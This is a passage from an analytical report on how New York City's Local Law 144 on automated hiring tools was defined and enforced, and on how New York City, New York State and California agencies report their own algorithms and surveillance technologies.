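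In *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), ADP, which sells payroll and hiring software, welcomed the three-part test because it limited the law to cases where a tool is the "primary factor" in a decision and left out "supplemental uses" of machine learning. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the department to narrow the definition further by striking the second and third tests, which would leave only sole reliance, and by exempting automated searches of résumés for skills and experience. It argued that in a tight labor market, employers needed software to consider more applicants, and that AI helped them avoid their own unconscious bias.

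The volume of applications is a problem for large employers. In the department's online docket, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital system NYU Langone Health reported receiving 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, or about 29 per position. It said it needed data analytics to process them effectively. It objected mainly to the requirement that employers give ten business days' notice before using a tool. A narrow definition would spare many employers that delay.

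Another commenter on the docket, who signed as Tim, asked the department to compare the software with what it replaces. He described a recruiter who glances at a résumé for ten seconds, decides by instinct and doesn't record why. This is probably the best argument for a narrow law, because a broad definition could push some employers back to instinct if they must pay to audit software but not recruiters' decisions. However, this argument is about whether to audit hiring software at all, and it doesn't justify auditing a program that supplies 31% of the total while exempting one that supplies 45%.

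Critics focused on how easily an employer could avoid the law by describing its use of an algorithm differently. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would present any algorithm as one part of a holistic review in which no factor outweighs the rest. BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms, wrote that in its experience employers very rarely use software in any of the three ways. For example, an interview tool may show a recruiter a personality score next to the candidate's profile. The employer can then say that the score was neither the only factor nor the main one. BABL AI stood to gain from a law that required more audits, but it also had reason to know how these products work.

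The Center for Democracy & Technology feared that employers would call outputs "recommendations" and that managers would then rubber-stamp them. On a fair reading, a manager who rubber-stamps an output relies solely on it, so the first test covers the practice. But this is hard to prove, because the manager can always claim to have considered something else.

The critics' proposed fixes had drawbacks too. Sanford Heisler Sharp wanted to delete the comparison of weights from the second test, which would cover any output an employer uses as one of several criteria. A score worth 2% would then "substantially" assist a decision, which stretches the word's meaning. The Center for Democracy & Technology suggested covering any output that is "an important or significant factor." This would cover the score worth 45% and probably exclude the one worth 2%. Employers would have to guess about scores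 in between, but the existing test also requires some guessing and has a stranger cutoff.

The department ultimately kept the three-part test as it stood in December, without striking the second and third tests as the Chamber had asked or restoring "or modify." Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition, and interviewees who knew the drafting process blamed both vendors and large employers. But the January comments cannot have produced the test, because it was already in the department's first draft. Some interviewees also complained that "substantially assist" was added at the last minute. Those words have been in the law since 2021, so the complaint better fits the department's later interpretation of them.

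### Dropping the cross-validation condition

The final rule widened the definition of the techniques that count. Both drafts had set three conditions. The software had to generate a prediction or classification. A computer had to identify, at least in part, the inputs, their relative importance and other parameters. Someone also had to refine the inputs and parameters "through cross-validation or by using training and testing data."

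Cross-validation checks whether a model works on cases it has not seen. A developer might divide the records of 1,000 past applicants into five groups of 200, fit the model to four of them, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has served as the test. A developer using training and testing data divides the records only once. Both methods are good practice, so it was strange to make them a condition of coverage. A vendor that fitted a formula to all 1,000 records and never tested it could have argued that its product was exempt, while a more careful competitor would have needed an audit.

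The department deleted the condition in April 2023, saying the change was meant "to expand its scope." It also loosened the second condition slightly, so that a computer has to identify "other parameters" only if there are any. BABL AI had asked the department to drop the technique definition entirely, warning that simple algorithms can also amplify discrimination and that a vendor could design one to avoid the rule. Another commenter, Mike Fetzer, had asked for a narrower definition that focused on AI and machine learning and left out "statistical modelling" and "data analytics."

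The remaining definition is fairly broad. It covers an ordinary regression if a computer works out how much each input should count, although Groves and colleagues describe it as confined to deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most recent AI. They are right that it leaves out formulas whose weights people set by hand, even if the weights are intentionally discriminatory. For example, a manager who adds five points for a degree from a favored college and deducts three for a gap in employment needs no audit, no matter how many applicants the formula rejects.

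Deleting the cross-validation condition made less difference than the three-part test of how heavily an employer relies on a tool, because a tool must satisfy every part of the definition. Suppose employers in the city use 100 hiring tools, of which 60 meet the technique definition with the condition and 80 meet it without. If employers rely on only one in ten tools heavily enough to pass the three-part test, the deletion raises the number of covered tools from six to eight. If the department had instead kept the condition and loosened the three-part test so that half of the tools passed, the number would have risen from six to 30. The actual increase was probably smaller than two tools in 100, because testing on separate data is routine in machine learning and few products would have fallen outside the definition by skipping it.

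The two requirements also differ in who can check them. A vendor knows whether its program learned its weights from data, and the answer is the same for every customer. But how heavily an employer relies on the program depends on that employer's habits. Groves and colleagues point out that two employers using the same model from the same vendor can reach different conclusions about whether the law applies to them.

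## What happened when employers decided whether the law applied to them?

Very few employers posted a bias audit after New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so researchers had to search company websites one at a time. In one sample, they found audits from about one employer in twenty. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether it relies on its software enough to need an audit.

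### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits as a job applicant might. Wright and colleagues (2024, *Null Compliance*) trained the students and gave them a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mainly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. A student spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for an audit and for the notice that employers must give candidates. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

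| Employers | Searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers posted both documents. The students may have overlooked some audits, since employers put them anywhere from a page footer to a list of frequently asked questions, and the researchers found two more through the emails. But the sample also favored employers with audits, because before drawing it the researchers had added 14 employers whose audits they already knew about from a pilot search. If all 14 were in the final pool of 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them on average. Among employers that weren't added this way, the share with a posted audit was probably below 5%.

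Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for the other employers rather than calling them violators. An observer who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, because the observer doesn't know whether the law applied. The term describes what the public knows, since each employer is in fact either complying or not.

The students' findings are consistent with either high or low compliance, depending on how many of the 267 employers the law covered. Suppose all 14 employers with city jobs and a posted audit were required to have one. If the law covered only 20 employers, 70% of them had posted an audit. If it covered 200, only 7% had. Even that assumption is doubtful, because employers sometimes publish audits they may not need. One company in the study posted an audit below a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't an automated employment decision tool (AEDT).

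A longer search found more audits but ran into the same problem. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, a team led from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for every audit published under the law. They read careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, ran keyword searches, and compared their list with those of other researchers. They also searched auditors' websites, where one audit sometimes led to several more by the same firm. By early November 2024, they had 44 reports posted by 31 organizations, including some software vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or positions.

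The team found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies, and contrasted this with an industry report that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant tracking software. The difference between these figures doesn't measure how many companies broke the law, because some tracking software does little more than store applications, some of these companies may not hire in New York, and a program that ranks applicants may still fall outside the three-part test.

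The drop-off after the first year is harder to explain innocently. An employer may not keep using a covered tool once its latest audit is more than a year old, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Most of the organizations behind the other 12 presumably once thought they needed an audit. Some may have dropped the tool or given its scores less weight, and an audit from the last weeks of 2023 wasn't yet due for renewal when the search ended. Others may have let the audit lapse, but again, which ones did so can't be determined from the websites.

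### What the published audits leave out

Employers' choices also affect which results the public sees. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing that number. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 they collected. But auditors told Groves and colleagues, who also studied the law, that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8.

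Employers seem to publish good results and keep bad ones to themselves. Wright and colleagues think so too, although they can't rule out faulty measurement. They know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before their search began. The employer didn't answer when they asked about it, and may just have stopped using the tool in New York.

In the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, which suggests that employers withheld unfavorable results less thoroughly than the earlier study implied. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier study's nine low ratios could have been spread across most of its 13 distinct reports, which averaged about 30 ratios each. Still, if about half of published audits contain a number that a plaintiff's lawyer could use, many employers were willing to publish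 unflattering results.

Missing information about applicants makes even a good ratio hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, employers lacked the race or sex of some of the people the tool had evaluated, and in several they lacked it for well over half. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues tested how much this could matter by recalculating each group's selection rate as if every unidentified applicant belonged to that group. They got the lowest possible rate by assuming the tool had rejected all of those applicants, and the highest by assuming it had selected them all.

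Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 20 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced 45 of 120 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio is actually 0.75. If all 20 were women and it advanced them, the ratio is about 1.08. The published figure of 0.9 is therefore compatible with women doing much worse than men or slightly better.

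Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That is the worst case, and the unidentified applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%. (In the example, ten of the 20 would be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be about 0.82.) Even 28% is a lot of uncertainty for a law that relies on publishing these ratios.

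An employer that accepts the law applies can also post an audit with almost no information about its own hiring. The rules let auditors pool data from many employers that use the same tool, so a company's audit may include few or none of its own applicants. When there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data instead, as they did in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor's test scores came from a random number generator.

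### Why an employer might post nothing

Of the 26 employers that answered Consumer Reports, 23 said that Local Law 144 didn't apply to them. This is the most direct evidence about the missing audits, but it is limited because most employers didn't reply. An employer that gave this answer might have no software that scores or ranks people, or it might have such software but believe that its recruiters don't rely on it enough for the law to apply.

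Some employers surely have no such software. Surveys suggest AI is common in hiring, but Wright and colleagues know of no reliable figure for how many employers use the kinds of tools the law is about.

Light reliance on automated tools probably explains more of the shortage of audits. If BABL AI was right that employers very rarely use software in any of the three ways the rule covers, there would be few audits even if every employer obeyed the law. But some employers seem to have misread the rule in their own favor. The students found statements assuring applicants that a company didn't rely solely on automated tools, which isn't enough for an exemption because sole reliance is only one of the rule's three tests.

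A few employers may have stopped using their tools in the city. One told Consumer Reports that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Wright and colleagues count this kind of rethinking as a benefit of the law. Whether it helps applicants depends on how the recruiters who replaced the software make decisions.

Lawyers may have told other employers not to publish. Several auditing firms reported that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues have no legal memo showing why, but the clients had a clear financial incentive. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would give the plaintiff evidence. An employer that follows such advice while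 still using the tool is breaking the law, so the advice would explain a violation rather than rule one out.

The remaining employers with covered tools never commissioned an audit. Some may not have heard of the law, and others may have been waiting for an auditor because the auditing industry was still new. Both explanations were more believable when the students searched, about four months after enforcement began, than they are now.

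Most likely, the law exempts many employers that use hiring software, and some of those it covers disobey it. Nobody can yet count either group, but fairly ordinary evidence would make that possible.

| Why there is no audit online | Is the employer breaking the law? | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| It has no software that scores or ranks people | No | Vendors' customer lists and the employer's purchasing records |
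| It has a tool but relies on it too little | No | Written weights, and logs of which applications recruiters opened |
| It switched the tool off for city jobs | No | The tool's settings before and after July 2023 |
| It has an audit but withheld it | Yes, if it still uses the tool | Auditors' contracts and client lists |
| It never audited a covered tool | Yes | Records of covered use and no contract with an auditor |

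The logs would be especially useful because they don't depend on how an employer describes its process. If recruiters at a company with 1,000 applicants opened only the 50 that the software ranked highest, the company could hardly claim the ranking was a minor factor.

Outside researchers can't get most of these records, and lawyers may keep some of them confidential. DLA Piper, for example, advises companies to consider a "privileged review" of their existing audits by outside counsel. A city inspector could still learn a good deal from a modest sample. If the city picked 100 employers at random from those that had posted nothing and found 20 using covered tools, the true share among all such employers would probably lie between about 13% and 29%. That range is wide, but it would show whether most of these employers are exempt from the law or ignoring it.

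### The companies the city checked

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed a group of employers, but its review could not find any that had wrongly decided they were exempt and posted nothing. The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits state and local agencies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025 and published its findings in December 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that the department had looked at 32 companies named in the Cornell and ACLU research. All 32 had already published audits, so the review could only reveal whether those audits were badly done.

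Even within this group, the department found just one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which nobody had fully investigated. These involved the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt also have a stake in the subject, because their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts bias audits and had produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

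For employers that posted nothing, the department relied on complaints. It received only two about automated hiring tools during the period the auditors studied, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news report. That count is a poor measure of how many employers broke the law. When the auditors placed test calls to 311, the city's information and complaint line, 75% never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation.

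A working phone line would have been of limited help. An applicant who gets a rejection email can't see whether software ranked her 5th or 500th, or how much weight the recruiter gave the ranking. The notice would tell her that a tool was involved, but an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't send one, so the people best placed to complain would be those whose employers had already admitted that the law applied.

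The department was also poorly equipped to check employers' claims that they were exempt. Commissioner Mayuga told the City Council that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said it would continue with an "education-first approach." The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had agreed to provide technical help, but *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) says the department didn't consistently use that help when deciding whether a tool counted as an AEDT, which the law leaves employers to decide first.

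Sources disagree about whether the department could investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no authority to do so. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it. The auditors' reading seems more likely to be right, because the department cited limited resources to explain its reliance on complaints, and a lack of legal authority would have been a much stronger reason.

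In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This was narrowly true, since the Comptroller's auditors hadn't measured how many employers had wrongly treated themselves as exempt, but the department had hardly looked for such evidence. The department agreed to adopt ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The agreed changes included better handling of complaints, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and more use of interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents.

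Interviews and demonstrations are good ways to find out how much weight an employer gives a score. However, the department declined to set up a process for finding possible violations beyond complaints, or to research why it received so few complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had identified, though it said it might review some of them. An employer that posted no audit and sent no notice therefore had little reason to expect an investigation.

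### Enforcement under a new commissioner

The department's leadership changed within weeks of the Comptroller's report. Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and put Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, in charge. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), a law firm's survey from April, describes new rules on hidden hotel fees, a lawsuit seeking to shut down a delivery company, and a settlement of more than $5 million with delivery platforms over minimum pay, but mentions no case under Local Law 144.

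The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did pursue companies that mistreat job seekers. In one case, it reported that CMP Employment Agency had to pay $2,266,500 in civil penalties and more than $979,600 in restitution over illegal advance fees. That kind of case is much easier to start, because a job seeker knows that she paid a fee and may have a receipt. If a program ranks an applicant too low for anyone to read her résumé, she has nothing comparable to show an investigator.

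The department can also build cases from companies' data, and it has become better at this. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that a new research division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers. The division's leader said her team would use analytics to strengthen wage and hour enforcement. If the department asked employers for their logs, similar analysis could show whether recruiters ever look past the top of an automated ranking.

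Levine had outlined an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October 2026 article in The Chief, a newspaper for city workers. In November, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, listed algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. It noted that the department now had more money and staff, and advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools.

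There still appears to be no public case against an employer under Local Law 144. The department may have acted without publicity, since Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions before mid-2025 as rare rather than absent. They add that the department didn't follow up to make sure employers fixed the problems. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt warned employers not to assume that quiet enforcement meant low risk, arguing that structured reviews can often detect violations that individual complaints wouldn't. So far, though, no public ruling has found that an employer wrongly decided the law didn't apply to it, or clarified the law's scope for careful employers.

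In May 2026, Julie Won, a City Council member from Queens, proposed an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight within the department. Hoodline reports that the office would take complaints through an online portal, educate the public and recommend enforcement actions. The office would fix the misdirected phone calls, but it would still depend heavily on people knowing that an algorithm had affected them.

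The New York City Council has also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees. The law requiring it, Local Law 25 of 2026 (*A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*), takes its definition of an automated employment decision tool from Local Law 144. Whoever carries out the study will therefore have to work out which employers' tools meet that definition, with no public record of how employers have applied it.

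## Do governments report their own algorithms when told to?

Governments report some of their algorithms when a law or policy requires it, but they often leave out systems the public already knows about. California's first inventory of high-risk systems, published in January 2025, was empty, although the state's prisons had for years used software to score inmates. New York State's first list omitted a facial recognition system that its motor vehicles department has used since 2010. New York City's list is longer and keeps growing, but state auditors say the city still has no complete inventory of its AI tools.

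An inventory law defines the software that agencies must report. A central technology office sends each agency a survey based on that definition, and an official there decides which of the agency's systems match. The central office then compiles and publishes the answers. It usually knows little about unreported systems, so it can't tell whether an agency that answered "none" has no such software, misread the definition or wanted to avoid questions.

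The reason for an omission matters because clearer guidance can correct a misreading but won't do much about an agency that wants to keep a system off the list. Motives are hard to establish from outside, but inconsistent answers are informative. Two agencies have given different answers about the same product, and one agency has changed its answer while the definition stayed the same.

### New York City's list grows to 86

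The New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 35 of 2022* (2022) in December 2021, two years after the city's task force finished its work without getting a list of systems. The law defines an "algorithmic tool" as technology derived from machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or similar methods. The tool must also help an agency make decisions or carry out policies that materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests. The law explicitly excludes spreadsheets, so an agency probably doesn't have to report a spreadsheet that ranks families for help with rent.

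Every year, each agency must report any such tool it used even once in the previous calendar year. It must describe the tool's purpose, its data and any vendor's involvement. The law sets no penalty for leaving a tool out and doesn't require anyone to check the reports. It also forbids agencies from disclosing information that would endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation.

NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) gives the totals so far:

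| Year of use | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

In the latest round, 58 agencies took part, so 39 of them reported nothing.

Little of the growth came from asking more agencies to report. In October 2024, city officials told the Council that they had invited 24 more offices to take part, according to a transcript on citymeetings.nyc (2024). The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) lists only 12 newcomers. Together they reported one tool, an image generator that the Commission on Racial Equity used for social media. Two more agencies joined the following year and added two tools. Most of the increase for 2025 came from agencies that had filed before, including six that reported no tools for 2024 and a combined 13 for 2025.

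Some of those tools were probably new, but the city had also clarified its guidance for the 2024 reports, telling agencies to count tools that create or edit information for the public. City & State (2026) found that one department had reported using a free version of Google's Gemini chatbot to make an icon for a noise app. An official who left an image generator off an earlier list was probably not hiding anything, so at least some of the gaps in the city's list look like honest uncertainty about the vague phrase "materially impact."

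The guidance also makes the total less informative, because the app icon and a child welfare model that predicts which children are most likely to suffer severe harm each count as one tool. The city investigates about 50,000 child welfare cases a year and uses the model's predictions to choose the 3,000 or so that it can give an extra quality review. An agency has more reason to avoid questions about such a model than about an icon, yet the child welfare agency reported it. The police reported three tools, one fewer than the year before. Nothing in the reports shows that they should have listed more, but the exception for public safety and investigations makes their answer especially hard for outsiders to assess.

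In August 2026, the State Comptroller's office followed up on a 2023 audit of New York City's AI oversight. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the auditors were concerned about how much the city relied on agencies to report their own tools and on risk assessments that were sometimes voluntary. The city replied that its latest report had documented a record number of tools. That doesn't answer the auditors' concern, because a count of reported tools doesn't show how many went unreported.

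But part of the gap comes from the law itself. According to Smart Cities Dive, the auditors found that the city still lacked a consensus on what AI means. Officials had also told the Council in 2024 that some uses of AI are not algorithmic tools under Local Law 35. An agency that uses a chatbot only to summarize internal memos can legally leave the chatbot off the list.

The Council has since required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyze agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. City Hall told City & State that summer that it had budgeted six positions for the office, but it had announced nothing further about the office's work.

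### Reported by one New York State agency and not by another

Auditors from the Comptroller's office also examined AI at four New York State agencies, publishing their findings in April 2025. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* (Werner, 2025) reports that the Office for the Aging was unsure whether the state's AI policy covered a companion device it gave to older people. Its uncertainty was reasonable, since the policy offered little practical guidance and a talking companion doesn't obviously make decisions about anyone.

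The Department of Motor Vehicles was the only one of the four with its own rules for overseeing AI, but it exempted its facial recognition system from them. Government Technology reports that this went against a determination by the state's Office of Information Technology Services, which sets AI policy. Facial recognition is AI under almost any definition, so confusion is an unlikely explanation for the exemption. The department may have wanted to avoid reviewing a system it had relied on for well over a decade, although there is no direct evidence of its motive.

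The state published its first inventory that December. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported any programs, 19 in total. The Office for the Aging listed its companion robots. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed one tool for verifying documents and another for translating forms, but the inventory still omitted facial recognition.

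State contract records show that both the State Police and the homeland security department use Dataminr, a service that uses AI to monitor for threats, but only the homeland security department's use appears in the inventory. The State Police told Zou that they use Dataminr "for notifications only, not for criminal investigations." They may sincerely believe that an alert doesn't "directly impact the public," which is the state's test. But the state's definition includes analyses used by law enforcement, and the homeland security department evidently thought that its own use counted.

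Neither omission proves that an agency failed to report. Agencies could ask the technology office to withhold entries from the public list for privacy or safety reasons, and the office hasn't disclosed how many did. Its director, Dru Rai, told legislators the list seemed short but he wasn't sure whether withheld entries were the reason. His office had collected the submissions, so it should have been able to find out.

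Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told Zou that agencies could reasonably differ over whether the state's wording covers routine internal tools, such as software that prioritizes permit applications. She preferred the federal approach, in which agencies say whether a system could harm people's civil rights, privacy, health or safety, and their answers then go through several stages of review.

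Other systems are missing because of who uses them. The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services funds license plate readers and other technology for local police, but it told Zou that, according to the technology office, the division used nothing that met the state's definition of AI. Local police departments run the equipment and decide how to spend their grants, and the reporting requirement doesn't appear to cover them, so a surveillance system the state pays for can be missing from every state list.

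State legislators had sought stricter disclosure through the LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government). Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it in 2023, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in late 2024. The final version lets the state redact details from the public inventory, and Gonzalez blames Hochul for weakening the act.

In June 2026, the technology office narrowed the reporting requirement in its policy from "state entities" to "state agencies." It hasn't said whether the new wording covers bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs New York City's subway. The office also dropped a provision that would have required some agencies to assess their AI tools jointly with it, leaving them to do so largely on their own. The state plans to publish its second inventory on December 30, 2026.

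### California's answer changes from none to six

California's Assembly Bill 302, signed in October 2023, requires a yearly inventory of "high-risk" automated decision systems. These systems make discretionary decisions for officials, or help officials make them, when the result has "a legal or similarly significant effect." The law gives housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as examples. The California Department of Technology surveyed 204 agencies for the first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). It received 198 answers, none of which reported a high-risk system.

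CalMatters (2025), a news site that covers the state government, pointed to two systems that seemed to fit the definition. The corrections department used a program called COMPAS to assess prisoners' risks and needs. The employment department had used Thomson Reuters software to score unemployment claims for fraud. In late 2020, after using the scores, it paused benefits for 1.1 million people, and about 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, said agencies had to interpret the law themselves and his department knew only what they reported.

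Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who research surveillance and technology, requested the data behind the inventory. They write in a CalMatters guest commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use* (2026), that they received a single spreadsheet with "no" entered for each agency.

The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use, one in development, and one that a university campus had abandoned. The table shows what happened to the systems that CalMatters named, another corrections tool, and two systems that Copeland and Glaberson say are still missing.

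| System | What it does | In the first inventory? | In the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Assesses prisoners' needs and recommends programs | No | Yes |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Predicts whether people leaving prison will be arrested for a felony | No | Yes |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Sorts unemployment claims by risk | No | Yes |
| Uniformity Assessment System | Has led to cuts in home care for disabled people | No | No |
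| Medi-Cal risk model | Predicts the risks of patients in the state's public health insurance program | No | No |

The legal definition was the same in both years, so it can't explain why agencies changed their answers about the first three systems. COMPAS wasn't new either, since CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the corrections department had used it for at least a decade.

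The law covers systems that "assist" decisions, so the corrections department would have had a weak case the first time if it had argued that COMPAS only informs staff, who can override it. The argument is even weaker for the other corrections tool, which scores people from 1 to 5. Anyone who scores 5 can't join the state's community reentry programs, which is a significant effect. The original omission may have been carelessness with a new form rather than concealment. The technology department attributed the longer second list to its more thorough evaluation of agencies' responses.

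The employment department had a clearer reason to withhold information. In 2025, it refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the fraud software, saying the details could help criminals. That is a good reason not to publish how the scoring works, but it doesn't justify reporting that the department had no high-risk systems if it was still using one.

Agencies may also have had a financial reason to answer "no." Legislative staff had estimated that a separate bill requiring risk assessments of similar systems would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If such a bill passed, an agency that had reported a system could expect to pay for assessing it. Nobody has shown that any agency answered "no" for this reason, but the estimates suggest that legislative staff expected the state to have many such systems.

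For the second inventory, the technology department interviewed agencies that reported high-risk systems. Six agencies then withdrew seven systems after deciding that they didn't meet the definition, and the department agreed. Most of these withdrawals look right. One system was a cybersecurity tool, and another was traffic research that didn't affect particular people. The Department of Rehabilitation's "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is harder to judge. The agency said it involved only compilations of data, which the law excludes, but the name suggests that it does more than compile data.

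The department does not describe similar interviews with the 165 agencies that answered the survey and reported nothing, although it did let agencies add systems after the deadline. Its interviews could therefore remove systems that agencies had wrongly included but were unlikely to find ones they had wrongly omitted. Even a small spot check would have helped. If 16 of the 165 agencies had overlooked a high-risk system, interviewing 30 at random would have had about a 97% chance of reaching at least one of the 16.

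The department also created some uncertainty. It wrote that the six areas named in the law omit others that high-risk systems might affect, such as taxes. But the law introduces those areas with the word "including," which normally means a list is not exhaustive. The employment department reported its system under "unemployment insurance," and the cannabis department reported one under "regulatory compliance," neither of which is on the list. A tax agency that read the department's explanation could in good faith fail to report a system with equally serious effects.

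### One policy for several police tools

Grouping systems together in an inventory can also hide individual ones. New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for their surveillance technologies, covering what each can do, the rules for using it and who can get its data. They must post a draft for any new technology at least 90 days before using it. The police published 36 policies, several of which covered whole groups of tools.

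New York City police tested Digidog, a robot dog carrying cameras and microphones, and treated it as covered by their policy on "situational awareness cameras." As a result, they disclosed nothing about the robot's ability to move around, its safety or any unequal effects it might have on different groups. The police department's inspector general objected to including Digidog under that policy in the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022).

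The police replied that many of their tools did much the same thing and that the act didn't require an inventory of every technology. They said grouping had also helped them meet the law's 180-day deadline and spared officers from memorizing repetitive policies. The inspector general answered that the act refers to "a surveillance technology," in the singular. The act also has a separate procedure for enhancements to existing technology, which suggests the Council didn't expect the police to add entirely new tools to old policies.

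The inspector general had the better reading, but it doesn't settle what counts as one technology. Two similar cameras from different manufacturers hardly need separate policies, so the police could reasonably doubt that every tool needed its own. That doubt was harder to justify for a walking robot. Adding a tool to an existing policy also let the police start using it without 90 days' notice or public comment, and the earlier backlash against Digidog gave them a reason to avoid that process.

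City & State (2024) reports that the inspector general's office later approved of including the K5, a security robot, in the camera policy because the technologies were "substantially similar," but still objected to including Digidog. At a Council hearing in February 2025, Deputy Commissioner Michael Gerber promised a separate policy for Digidog and agreed that the police needed to split up some other policies, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's compliance with POST Act and IUP grouping practices* (2025).

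New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56 of 2025* (2025) then required a separate policy for each new and distinct technology, and defined technologies as distinct if they "differ in function." Its examples list fixed cameras separately from cameras on autonomous robots. This test seems stricter than the inspector general's approach to the K5. The police must also name each product and its manufacturer unless doing so would endanger people or interfere with an active investigation.

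"Function" still leaves room for argument, since the police could describe both a fixed camera and a robot's camera as recording video. But the examples limit that argument, and investigators can now check the police's descriptions. The list the police gave the inspector general for the 2022 report grouped some technologies together and didn't explain what each one could do. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* (2025) requires the police to give the Department of Investigation, on request, an itemized list that includes each technology's functions. Every six months, the police must also report what they have acquired or stopped using. Local Law 35 gives nobody a comparable power to check other agencies' lists.

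San Diego's 2022 surveillance ordinance imposed a much heavier duty than the POST Act. It applied to all city departments and required the city council to approve each covered technology, including equipment already in use, after a review by a privacy advisory board. Because its definition of covered technology was so broad, departments had to seek approval for much ordinary equipment. The city extended the deadline for existing technology and then, in 2024, amended the ordinance to exempt more of it.

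Copeland and Glaberson object that inventories are based on the assumption that agencies may use these systems. San Diego's approach partly answers this objection, because a council with the power of approval can refuse. But a broad definition creates much more work when each covered item needs a review and a vote than when it needs only an entry on a list, so San Diego had a legitimate reason to narrow its ordinance. Its departments also had an interest in escaping review. Even so, the council had to amend the law in public to make the exemptions, while New York's police had reduced their disclosures by deciding which tools could share a policy.

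## How much must a machine contribute before a state law applies?

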